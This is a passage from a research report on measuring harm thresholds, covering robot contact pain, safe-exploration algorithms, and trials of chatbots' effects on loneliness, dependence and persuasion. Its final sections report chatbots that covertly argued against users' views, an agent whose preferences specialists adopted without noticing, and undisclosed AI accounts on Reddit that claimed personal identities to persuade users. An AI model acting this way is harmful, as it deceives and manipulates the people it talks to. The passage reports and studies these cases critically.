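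The comparison is rough, partly because the contact areas differ. The Magdeburg team pressed with a plunger of almost two square centimetres and treated contact areas of half a square centimetre as sharp, so its limit does not strictly apply to a patch half that size. The team also recorded the highest pressure anywhere under the plunger, whereas 60 is an average over the patch, and the peak could be higher. An ordinary hug spreads the force over about 16 square centimetres, which keeps the pressure below 1 newton per square centimetre, far below either limit.

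If the Magdeburg limit applied to such a small patch, the cap would have to drop to 12.5 newtons, or to 9.5 newtons to allow for a 3-newton overshoot. Users could make that change immediately, because the robot takes the cap as an input.

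## Can an agent learn an unknown limit without crossing it?

A safety shield can only enforce a limit that somebody has already measured. For a new tool, a new patient or a new kind of harm, the limit may not have been measured, so the agent has to find it itself. The Heaven or Hell problem shows that an agent with no prior knowledge cannot do this safely. Researchers have therefore worked out how much an agent has to know beforehand, or whom it has to be able to ask.

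### Enlarging a safe region

Bayesian optimization searches for the best settings for a machine in few trials. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next trial. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used the method on real hardware. The ordinary method can easily choose a dangerous setting, because it often tries settings far from any it has tested, where it learns most.

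Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, proposed a safe variant called SafeOpt. The user supplies a threshold $h$ below which the outcome must never fall, and at least one setting that is certainly safe. The user also supplies a number $L$, the most by which the outcome can change when the setting changes by one unit. If a tested setting $x'$ gave the outcome $f(x')$, then an untested setting $x$ at a distance $d(x', x)$ can be worse by at most $L\,d(x',x)$. SafeOpt therefore accepts $x$ as safe if

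$$f(x') - L\, d(x', x) \ge h.$$

Each newly accepted setting can be the starting point for the next extension. SafeOpt tries the accepted setting whose outcome is most uncertain, choosing only among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region. Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler version that always chose the most promising safe setting. It sometimes got stuck because it neglected mediocre settings at the edge of the region that would have led to better ones.

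Even SafeOpt can only find the best setting that a chain of safe steps can reach. If a painful range separates the starting point from a better setting, SafeOpt will never get the agent across it.

### Three steps towards a limit

Suppose an engineer wants to know how fast a light robot arm can move without hitting anything with a force above 140 newtons. The force rises by 293 newtons for every metre per second, but neither the engineer nor the agent knows this. The engineer assumes it rises by at most 400. In the spring model, $F = v\sqrt{cm}$, this corresponds to a stiffness $c$ of 80 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass $m$ of 2 kilograms, the highest values the engineer considers possible. The arm starts at 0.1 metres per second, which is certainly safe.

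A higher force is worse, so the inequality turns around. After measuring the force $F(v_n)$ at speed $v_n$, for example on a metal plate with a sensor, the agent may go up to

$$v_{n+1} = v_n + \frac{140 - F(v_n)}{400}.$$

| Trial | Speed (m/s) | Measured force (N) | Left to the limit (N) | Permitted increase (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 29.3 | 110.7 | 0.277 |
| Step 1 | 0.377 | 110.4 | 29.6 | 0.074 |
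| Step 2 | 0.451 | 132.1 | 7.9 | 0.020 |
| Step 3 | 0.471 | 137.9 | 2.1 | 0.005 |

The highest safe speed is $140/293$, or 0.478 metres per second. The arm gets within 2% of it in three steps and never exceeds it. If $s$ is the true slope, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by

$$1 - \frac{s}{L} = 1 - \frac{293}{400} \approx 0.27.$$

As long as $L$ is at least as large as $s$, this factor can't be negative, so the arm approaches the limit from below.

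If the engineer assumes a slope of only 200, the factor becomes negative and the first step goes too far. The agent calculates that it may speed up by $110.7/200 = 0.554$ metres per second. At the resulting 0.654 metres per second, the arm strikes with 191 newtons, 51 more than the limit, which could hurt somebody. An assumed slope of 4,000 would be safe, but the arm would need about 52 steps to get as close as it does here in three.

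This agent learns how speed affects force, but not how much force causes pain. To learn where pain begins, it would need a measure of pain, such as a person's rating from 0 to 10. Suppose no one's rating should exceed 3, and the rating can't rise by more than one point per 10 newtons. After a contact rated 0, the agent may add up to 30 newtons, but after one rated 2, it may add only 10. The volunteer studies worked much the same way, except that physicians and engineers judged how large the steps could be.

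### Films, rats and a drone

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on existing data. In one test, it recommended films and had to avoid any the user had rated below the average of all ratings. In another, it chose patterns of electrical stimulation for rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern can be painful. An ordinary algorithm soon chose films and patterns below the threshold. SafeOpt also did so, but very rarely.

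*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reported the first test on a real robot. The researchers used a modified SafeOpt to tune two numbers that determine how a small four-rotor drone corrects its position. The drone started with values that made it fly badly but steadily. In each trial it had five seconds to move one metre, and the researchers scored how well it did. They counted a score below the threshold as unsafe, since an unstable drone normally scores much worse than a stable one.

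The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have crashed the drone. None of its 30 trials scored below the threshold, and it found a controller that was fast and smooth. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with an unstable combination. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the threshold must be somewhat below the starting controller's score, because otherwise the algorithm can't classify any neighbouring combination as safe.

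### What if harm grows faster than expected?

Real measurements contain errors, so SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for every setting. It treats $\mu - \beta\sigma$ as the worst outcome to expect. Theory provides a formula for $\beta$ that keeps the chance of ever crossing the threshold below a chosen level, such as 1%. But the formula requires an upper bound on the unknown function's "RKHS norm", which roughly measures how large and wiggly the function is. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that they know of no way to derive such a bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. They found that researchers had instead set $\beta$ by rule of thumb, usually to 2, 3 or 4. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2, so the theory did not guarantee the drone's safe flights.

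Fiedler and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of SafeOpt on an artificial function. When $\beta$ was set to 2, 2,862 runs crossed the threshold. None did with the proper formula for $\beta$ and the function's true norm. With the same formula but too small a norm, 1,338 runs crossed it, when the formula should have allowed about 100 at most. Tests on one function can't show how often this happens in practice, but they show that a method with a safety proof can fail often when a user guesses one of its inputs.

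Their alternative uses the statistical model only to choose between safe settings. To decide which settings are safe, it relies on the maximum slope $L$ and on a maximum measurement error $E$. After measuring $y$ at $x'$, it accepts $x$ if $y - E - L\,d(x',x) \ge h$. The proof takes one line. The true outcome at $x'$ is at least $y - E$, and the outcome at $x$ can be lower by at most $L\,d(x',x)$, so

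$$f(x) \;\ge\; f(x') - L\,d(x',x) \;\ge\; y - E - L\,d(x',x) \;\ge\; h.$$

If both numbers are right, the agent is certain to stay within the limit. For the arm, a possible sensor error of 5 newtons would reduce the first step from 0.277 to 0.264 metres per second. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that the method always explores well, although it did in their tests. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) describes the method's first use on a safety-critical problem outside simulation.

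The user still has to know $L$. Fiedler and colleagues explain that the agent can't safely estimate it by trial, because every trial that would reveal the slope has to be safe already. Human tissue stiffens under compression, so an agent that estimated the slope from its first light taps would probably estimate it too low and overshoot the limit.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm from data, with a statistical guarantee, and test their method on a real balancing pole. But in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) prefer a slope bound from physics or a detailed simulation, because practitioners can judge whether it is plausible. This works for force, where physics connects speed, mass and stiffness, but no comparable formula gives the rate at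 which discomfort grows.

Tuning a machine is also simpler than acting in the world, because each trial starts afresh. A moving robot can reach a harmless position from which every way out is harmful, for example with its gripper between a person's arm and their body. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore adds to SafeOpt's rule the requirement that the agent visit a new state only if it can both reach it and return from it safely.

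### Constrained reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning under constraints has a more modest aim. Besides the reward $r$, the agent receives a cost $c$, such as 1 for each hard contact, and has to keep its expected total cost within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

A common method turns the constraint into a penalty whose size adjusts itself. The agent maximizes $r - \lambda c$, and after each round of practice the algorithm compares the measured cost $C$ with the budget:

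$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. This fixes one fault of the fixed penalty for bruises, which was too small to make the arm slow down. If the arm bruises people too often, $\lambda$ rises until it does slow down. But $\lambda$ rises only after the arm has exceeded its budget, so the method learns from the violations it should prevent. Starting with a large $\lambda$ merely postpones the problem. While the cost is below budget, the rule keeps lowering $\lambda$, and the arm gets bolder until it exceeds the budget again.

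Such methods suit training in a simulator, where only the final policy has to satisfy the constraint. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* makes the same distinction in Bayesian optimization between "constrained" methods and "safe" ones such as SafeOpt.

Some methods guarantee that a learning agent never exceeds its budget. According to Plaut and colleagues, two of the most relevant assume that the agent observes its costs, periodically returns to the start, and knows a policy that satisfies the constraint by some margin. Liaw and Plaut add that such methods generally require knowing the size of that margin and an upper bound on the harm a single step can do.

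Suppose an agent's budget is an average cost of 0.3 per step, its known policy has an average cost of 0.1, and no action can cost more than 1. If the agent tries unknown actions in a share $p$ of its steps, its expected cost per step is at most $0.1(1-p) + p$, which stays within the budget as long as $p$ is no more than 22%. If a single action could cost 100, the permitted share would fall to 0.2%, and without any upper bound it would be zero. Because the budget limits only the average, the agent can keep to it even if some of its experiments do the greatest harm possible. That may be acceptable when the harm is a scratched part, but not when it is a broken finger.

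### What demonstrations leave out

An agent can also try to infer the limit just by watching people who already respect it, so it harms nobody in the process. Suppose a skilled worker guides the arm through 200 handovers, always at 0.3 metres per second or less, although faster handovers would save time. If the agent knows that the worker wanted to save time, it can infer that something ruled out higher speeds. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning does this systematically, by looking for constraints under which the demonstrated behaviour would have been the best available.

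This reasoning works only if the agent is right about why the worker moved slowly. The worker may have been protecting fragile parts or a colleague's hand, or may have moved slowly out of habit. An agent that misreads the reason will apply the limit in the wrong places. For example, if it wrongly assumes the worker was protecting fragile parts, it may speed up with a sturdy part when a colleague's hand is nearby.

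Even with the right reason, the agent can't tell how much margin the worker left. If the true limit is 0.478 metres per second, as in the earlier example, an arm that never exceeds the demonstrated speed is safe but gives up more than a third of the speed it could use. It would have to exceed the demonstrated speed to find out whether it could go faster.

Demonstrations are least informative about harmful actions that nobody had a reason to take. No worker swings a gripper past a colleague's face during a normal handover, because the task doesn't require it. The recordings look the same whether that movement is forbidden or merely useless. If the agent later gets a task in which the quickest path runs at face height, it can't tell from the recordings that it should avoid that path.

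Harmless demonstrations also don't prove that an action is safe. If each handover carried a 1.5% risk of injury, 200 in a row would still cause no injuries about 5% of the time. If the worker causes harm without noticing, for example by hurting someone who doesn't complain, the agent will learn to cause the same harm.

### Asking a mentor

A fixed set of recordings can't answer questions about new situations, but a mentor can. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent meets a situation $x_t$ in each of $T$ rounds and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do. The agent never learns how risky an action was. Write $\mu_t$ for the chance that the agent gets through round $t$ without catastrophe and $\mu_t^m$ for the chance with the mentor's action. The agent's extra risk is

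$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t^m - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t.$$

Plaut and colleagues want this number to approach zero as $T$ grows, while the agent asks in an ever smaller share of rounds.

Plaut and colleagues assume that safe actions carry over to similar situations. If the mentor chose an action in situation $x'$, then taking the same action in situation $x$ is worse than the mentor's choice for $x$ by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. They prove that, despite this assumption, any agent that asks the mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent knows $L$ and every future situation in advance.

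The proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, spread evenly over 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It must then guess in at least 9,000 sections, and will be wrong in about 450,000 rounds. With $L = 1$, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all those mistakes is about $e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000} = e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000. An agent could ask once in every section, but for any vanishing rate of questions there is an environment with sections so small that the agent cannot cover them all.

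The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the agent can learn. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class with finite VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, which measure how freely the policies in a class can vary from one situation to the next. "Slow down when the person is closer than some distance $r$" is a simple class, since a single number determines the whole policy. The class in the impossibility proof is too rich because it allows a separate answer for every section. The proof for finite VC dimension also requires that situations arise with some randomness, so that an opponent can't pick each one exactly.

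Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that combines two simple habits:

1. The agent keeps a list of policies the mentor might be following. It asks at random moments and gives less weight to policies that predicted the wrong answer. This keeps the number of mistakes small.
2. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks. This keeps the risk of each mistake small.

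Both the total extra risk and the share of rounds with questions then fall to zero as $T$ grows. The total risk falls even though the agent acts for longer, because the agent knows $T$ in advance. For a longer run, it sets a stricter standard of similarity and asks more questions overall.

Unlike SafeOpt, this agent does not need to know $L$. It does need both assumptions, because even a learnable mentor is not enough if safe actions don't carry over to similar situations. The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may become just as reckless and still meet the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding applications that have no reliably safe mentor.

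### When there is no way back

That model covers only catastrophe, and it compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. In reality, an action can leave the agent in a situation it can't get out of. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the agent with a mentor that starts from the same place but follows its own path, so driving into a ditch that the mentor would have avoided counts against the agent even if it acts perfectly afterward.

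They prove that the agent can still earn nearly as much reward per step as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. The proof splits the agent's shortfall into two parts, one from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have and one from choosing worse actions in the situations it does reach. Any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense keeps both parts small, so they did not have to change the algorithm's basic idea.

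The guarantee is weak when situations are complicated. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. Ignoring constant factors, the bound after a million steps is about 3% for $n = 1$ but 53% for $n = 10$. Most of these questions are needed to cover the space of possible situations, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded data would make many of them unnecessary. Demonstrations may therefore be more useful as a starting point for questions than as the agent's only source of information.

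The algorithm also has to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They give the example of a 3-millimetre and a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, an agent that compared only the spots' sizes would wrongly treat them as similar.

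### Declining to act

A mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can only carry out an existing policy or do nothing. The policy is beneficial in one familiar situation, but it might do more harm the farther a new situation is from that one. Rewards change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the agent knows $L$.

Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that acts in the first round whatever the situation can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that caution can't always help. If every situation is so unfamiliar that a single attempt could lose as much as the agent could gain in its lifetime, the agent can't find out whether the policy works there without risking that loss, so it can only go on doing nothing.

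Their algorithm falls between these extremes. It acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation. It divides this region into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there does harm. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 14 for a million rounds. With $L = 1$, a single action inside the region can therefore lose at most slightly more than 14 points.

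Unlike SafeOpt, this agent crosses the boundary of harm, but only by a limited amount. That makes sense if losses can be added together and offset by later gains. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that every loss in their model can be made up if the agent runs for long enough, which is not true of a death or a lost limb. They also suggest that good results in one cell could justify enlarging the trusted region around it, which would make their method more like SafeOpt.

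### The conditions that recur

These methods make different assumptions, but each needs a safe starting point, some limit on sudden harm, and a source of information about harm, as the volunteer studies of pain did.

| Method | Safe start | Limit on sudden harm | Source of information | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt and its slope-only variant | A safe setting | Known maximum slope; SafeOpt also needs a norm bound | Measured outcomes | Stays within the limit, certainly or with high probability |
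| Constrained learning with a guarantee | A safe policy with room to spare | Known maximum cost per step | Observed costs | Keeps the expected cost within budget |
| Asking a mentor | None, because the agent can ask | Safe actions carry over to similar situations | The mentor's actions | Becomes almost as safe as the mentor |
| Declining to act | Doing nothing, and one familiar situation | Known maximum slope | Observed rewards | Does limited harm |

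An agent can't establish the limit on sudden harm through its own trials, because those trials are safe only if the limit already holds. Knowledge of the limit has to come from physics, earlier experiments or people who understand the harm.

An agent that can measure a warning such as mild discomfort needs less advice from a mentor, and an agent with a good mentor can avoid harms that give no warning. Plaut and colleagues would also like agents to learn from bad but survivable experiences, as people become more careful about food after serious food poisoning, but their model doesn't yet allow for this. For a new kind of harm, warnings may matter more than mentors, because a mentor can only pass on a limit that somebody has already learned.

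## Can the onset of non-physical harm be measured in people?

To find a warning sign for a new kind of harm, researchers have to expose people to something that might cause it and watch what happens. They have done this with robots that unsettle people without touching them and, more recently, with chatbots that might leave people lonelier, more dependent or persuaded without noticing. The robot experiments led to a speed limit that a robot's controller can apply. The chatbot trials have measured average effects, most of them small, but nobody has found a level at which harm begins.

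### Strain beside a robot

A robot arm can stay below every pain limit and still make someone jump, and a person who jumps may put a hand in its way. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) measured how often people startle. Twenty-nine volunteers answered quiz questions on a tablet while an arm traced squares 44 centimetres away from it. Occasionally the arm moved straight towards the volunteer and stopped between 0 and 25 centimetres from the tablet. It approached at 0.25 metres per second in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 metre per second in another. Two people searched the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as rapid blinking, raised eyebrows or a sudden freeze, and agreed on most of them.

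The first approach, which nobody expected, produced far more of these signs than later ones. The researchers left it out and used the other approaches to calculate how often people startled at each distance and speed. They decided to accept a startle in 15% of approaches and drew a straight line for the controller to follow. The speeds they later tested fit the formula

$$v = 0.03 + 1.5\,d,$$

where $d$ is the distance from the tablet in metres. The arm may therefore move at 0.405 metres per second when it is 25 centimetres away, but only at 3 centimetres per second at the tablet's edge. If the injury limit is lower, the arm obeys that instead.

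In one test, 11 new volunteers startled in at most 5% of approaches that stopped at least 15 centimetres away. At 5 centimetres the figure was 14% or 19%, depending on who coded the video. At the tablet's edge it was 25% or 50%, although the robot arm was barely moving. Slowing down evidently doesn't help much once a robot is within a few centimetres of someone's fingers.

Like the pain limits, this limit depends on what share of affected people somebody chose to accept. A camera can record a startle, so volunteers don't have to report anything. But because the researchers left out the arm's first approach, the limit is based on people who already knew what the arm does, and a visitor may startle more often.

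Strain over a working day is harder to measure than a startle. *Pick the Right Co-Worker* (2022) compared assembly work with a human helper, with a robot, and with a robot that made its actions easier to follow. Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat from arousal, was mostly higher with a robot than with a human. Yet the median workload people reported was highest with the human, at 56.7, compared with 52.5 with the first robot and 40.3 with the one that was easier to follow. Skin conductance can rise from interest as well as stress, and people may not notice mild strain, so neither measure is clearly the right one. The pain researchers did not face this conflict because a person's report of pain is enough to establish it.

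Keeping volunteers safe also weakens the response being measured. For *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025), researchers had a robot walk at 2 metres per second and drop a screwdriver, but they told participants they would be in no danger and never aimed the robot at them. The researchers therefore expected low scores. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that people show clear signs of feeling unsafe mainly under unsafe conditions. Pain starts well before injury, so an experimenter can produce it safely, but fear may require at least the appearance of danger.

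Even without such measurements, the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires manufacturers to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and psychological stress to the minimum possible. Where people share a space with a moving machine, manufacturers must also take account of the stress that the interaction may cause. The regulation does not set a stress level or prescribe a way to measure stress, so a startle curve could support a manufacturer's case but would not prove compliance.

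### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot.

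Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent and saw less of other people, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores. This association was gradual and showed no threshold, but the analysis would probably have missed one because it used a single coefficient for daily time, which can only describe a straight line.

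Participants chose how long to use the chatbot. Someone who was having a bad month may have talked to it more because of that, so the trial doesn't show that the extra minutes caused the harm. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the slight fall in loneliness across all participants. Most people stayed far from serious dependence, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

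Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, came closer to a pain experiment by setting the dose themselves. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they used a steering vector, a pattern added to a language model's internal activity, to make the model behave more like a friend. Subtracting the pattern made the model colder and more formal. A multiplier $\lambda$ set the strength from $-1$ to $+1$, and a test with 297 people confirmed that they perceived the model as more relationship-seeking as $\lambda$ rose.

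The researchers then assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths for four weeks, and participants had a 5 to 10 minute conversation every weekday. On Fridays, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. This rating, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. It also rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same month, the relationship-seeking models' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4.

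The trial found that attachment varied with the dose, peaking at $\lambda = 0.5$ and falling at $\lambda = 1$, where the model's friendliness seems to have put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 had a $\lambda$ of about 0.28. Warmer models made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health, so the trial found an effect on attachment but did not detect harm.

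Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed both growing distress at separation and declining enjoyment, which they interpret as a sign of dependency. That share is less alarming than it sounds, because about 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated. Their figures imply that distress rose in about 68% of people and enjoyment fell in about 41%, and $0.68 \times 0.41 \approx 0.28$. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. For warm models combined with emotional topics, it was one in 11.

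### Taking the chatbot away

An experimenter can also remove an exposure that people already have, which is easier to justify than adding one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The fourteen-day group became less lonely and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was small, at 0.10 on the researchers' scale, but persisted two weeks after people resumed using AI. Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity, and some said that without it they asked other people for help instead. The trial could not reveal a threshold or a dose curve because it tested only two lengths of abstinence.

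Other trials found that chatbots had little effect of any kind. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes one in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of British Columbia with nearly 300 new students. Two weeks of texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, while a supportive chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

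A few weeks may be too short to detect harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained use to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey. The study also didn't assign anyone to use the service, so unhappy people may have used it more.

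### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to measure than dependence because researchers can ask people their opinion before and after an attempt to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one randomly chosen group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

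Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. If opinions follow a bell curve, the covert treatment moved the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and the open one to about the 64th. On a yes-or-no question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The experiment tested each kind of persuasion at only one level, so it did not find a threshold or a dose curve. An effect of 0.034 standard deviations also cannot be detected in one person, because ordinary changes of mind are far larger. Researchers can detect it only by comparing large groups, so they could not find an individual's threshold.

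A change of opinion is also a poor marker of harm. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by roughly 9 to 12 points in several versions of the treatment, which most people would call a benefit. Money is easy to count but is a poor marker too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured how much people gave to Save the Children after a conversation of about ten minutes, but a donor who gives more has not necessarily lost anything they value.

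People may also be unable to report what influenced them. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to work through a dataset with an AI agent. At four points, a coin flip decided which of two defensible methods the agent would favour. The specialists followed its preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Both methods were defensible, so following the agent did no obvious harm, but asking the specialists whether they felt influenced would have missed most of the effect.

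### A pain protocol for emotional dependence

The volunteer studies of pain suggest what a threshold experiment for emotional dependence would need. Kirk and colleagues have already built several parts of such an experiment.

| Step in the pain tests | Counterpart for dependence | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the dose precisely | Strength of relationship-seeking, minutes per day, number of weeks | Yes |
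| Start at a harmless level | A cold, formal model and a short conversation | Probably |
| Raise the dose until the marker appears | Make the model warmer every few weeks | Poorly |
| Watch for a mild marker that comes before harm | Sadness when the conversations end | Nobody has confirmed that it predicts harm |
| Let the volunteer feel the marker and stop | A weekly rating and a stop button | They may feel it, but not want to stop |
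| Let the effect fade before repeating | A break without the chatbot | Unknown |
| Exclude people at special risk | Screening for mental illness and isolation | Yes, but the results then leave them out |

The third step fails mainly because attachment takes time. A volunteer in the Magdeburg pendulum tests could receive a slightly harder blow after five seconds, but a volunteer who spent four weeks at each of Kirk and colleagues' five strengths would need 20 weeks. By the last strength, the earlier conversations might have changed how they reacted. Shorter steps would not help, because in the same research a single session had no detectable effect a month later on people's wish for AI companionship, while a month of sessions did.

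Researchers can avoid carry-over by giving each person only one dose, as Kirk and colleagues did. But they then learn much less about each person than from a series of blows, namely only whether the person's threshold $z$ is at or below the single dose $d$. With enough people, the share who show the marker at each dose could still trace out the distribution of thresholds,

$$q(d) = P(z \le d).$$

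If each person becomes attached once warmth passes their own threshold, the share of attached people can only stay level or rise as the dose increases, because anyone whose threshold lies below 0.5 has also passed it at 1. But average attachment was lower at 1 than at 0.5. If the share of attached people also fell, individual thresholds cannot explain the results. A designer could still set a maximum warmth, but a person could react to a moderate dose and not to a stronger one.

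The fourth step fails for lack of evidence. The Magdeburg physicians first confirmed on arms and legs that pain came well before serious damage. For dependence, someone would have to show that people who feel sad on a Friday are the ones who later withdraw from their friends. Kirk and colleagues found that separation distress went along with a stronger wish for future AI companionship, but wanting more of something is not yet harm, and people also feel sad when a good holiday ends. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that a review of 12 studies concluded that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, though people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots. Researchers are therefore looking for an early sign of a condition they have not yet clearly established.

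The fifth step fails because attachment makes people want to continue, and better measurement would not fix that. A volunteer can safely control a pain test because pain makes people want to stop. Kirk and colleagues gave every participant a "Report Harm" button that ended the conversation, and people used it only for technical problems. Perhaps nobody was harmed, but a participant who was becoming attached would have had no reason to press it.

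Someone else would therefore have to decide when to stop. The researchers could agree with each volunteer beforehand to end the trial if the volunteer's distress rises by a certain amount or they start seeing fewer friends. The Mainz physicians did something similar when they took a bruised woman out of their study. But ending a trial because someone sees fewer friends requires first deciding how much loss of company is too much.

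Such an experiment could show how much a given dose raises attachment on average, and in which groups, but not where a particular person's limit lies.

### When the harmed person is content

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 93.2% of participants agreed that they enjoyed the study. If that figure and the 23% with the dependency pattern come from the same sample, at least 16% of participants showed the pattern and also said they enjoyed the study. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found a similar combination among users of companion chatbots. One of the two groups with the highest scores for problematic use was named "Fulfilled Dependent Users".

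One response is to take such people at their word. Someone who likes talking to a chatbot every evening may have weighed it against their other options and made a sensible choice. If a researcher's questionnaire classifies this as problematic, it may be wrong. This view avoids treating adults as incompetent, but it implies that manipulation does no harm as long as the person doesn't notice it.

The opposite response is to count things an outsider can observe, such as evenings with friends, hours of sleep or money spent, and ignore how people feel. Zhao and colleagues partly did this when they recorded how many people their participants met. These measures can detect a change that the person hasn't noticed. But they don't show whether the change was bad for that person, since even an evening away from a violent partner would count as lost company.

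A better test may be to ask people before and after the trial rather than during it. Beforehand, volunteers could write down which changes in their lives they would regret. Afterwards, they could spend two weeks without the chatbot and then look at a record of what had changed. If they objected both times, their contentment during the trial would be weak evidence that they had not been harmed. If they approved both times, a researcher would need a strong reason to overrule them. This test relies on people's own judgment, but not on what they report while the chatbot is influencing them. It still fails for someone whose values have permanently changed, because they may sincerely approve of what they would once have rejected.

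A developer who relies only on satisfaction ratings will miss these cases, and training a model on users' approval could make them more common.

### What can volunteers agree to?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The users had not agreed to take part. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that 34 AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments without disclosing that they were AI. Some of the software inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. For each thread, it wrote sixteen replies and posted the one a language model judged best. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed a personal identity or experience, such as a profession.

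The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators informed users in April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

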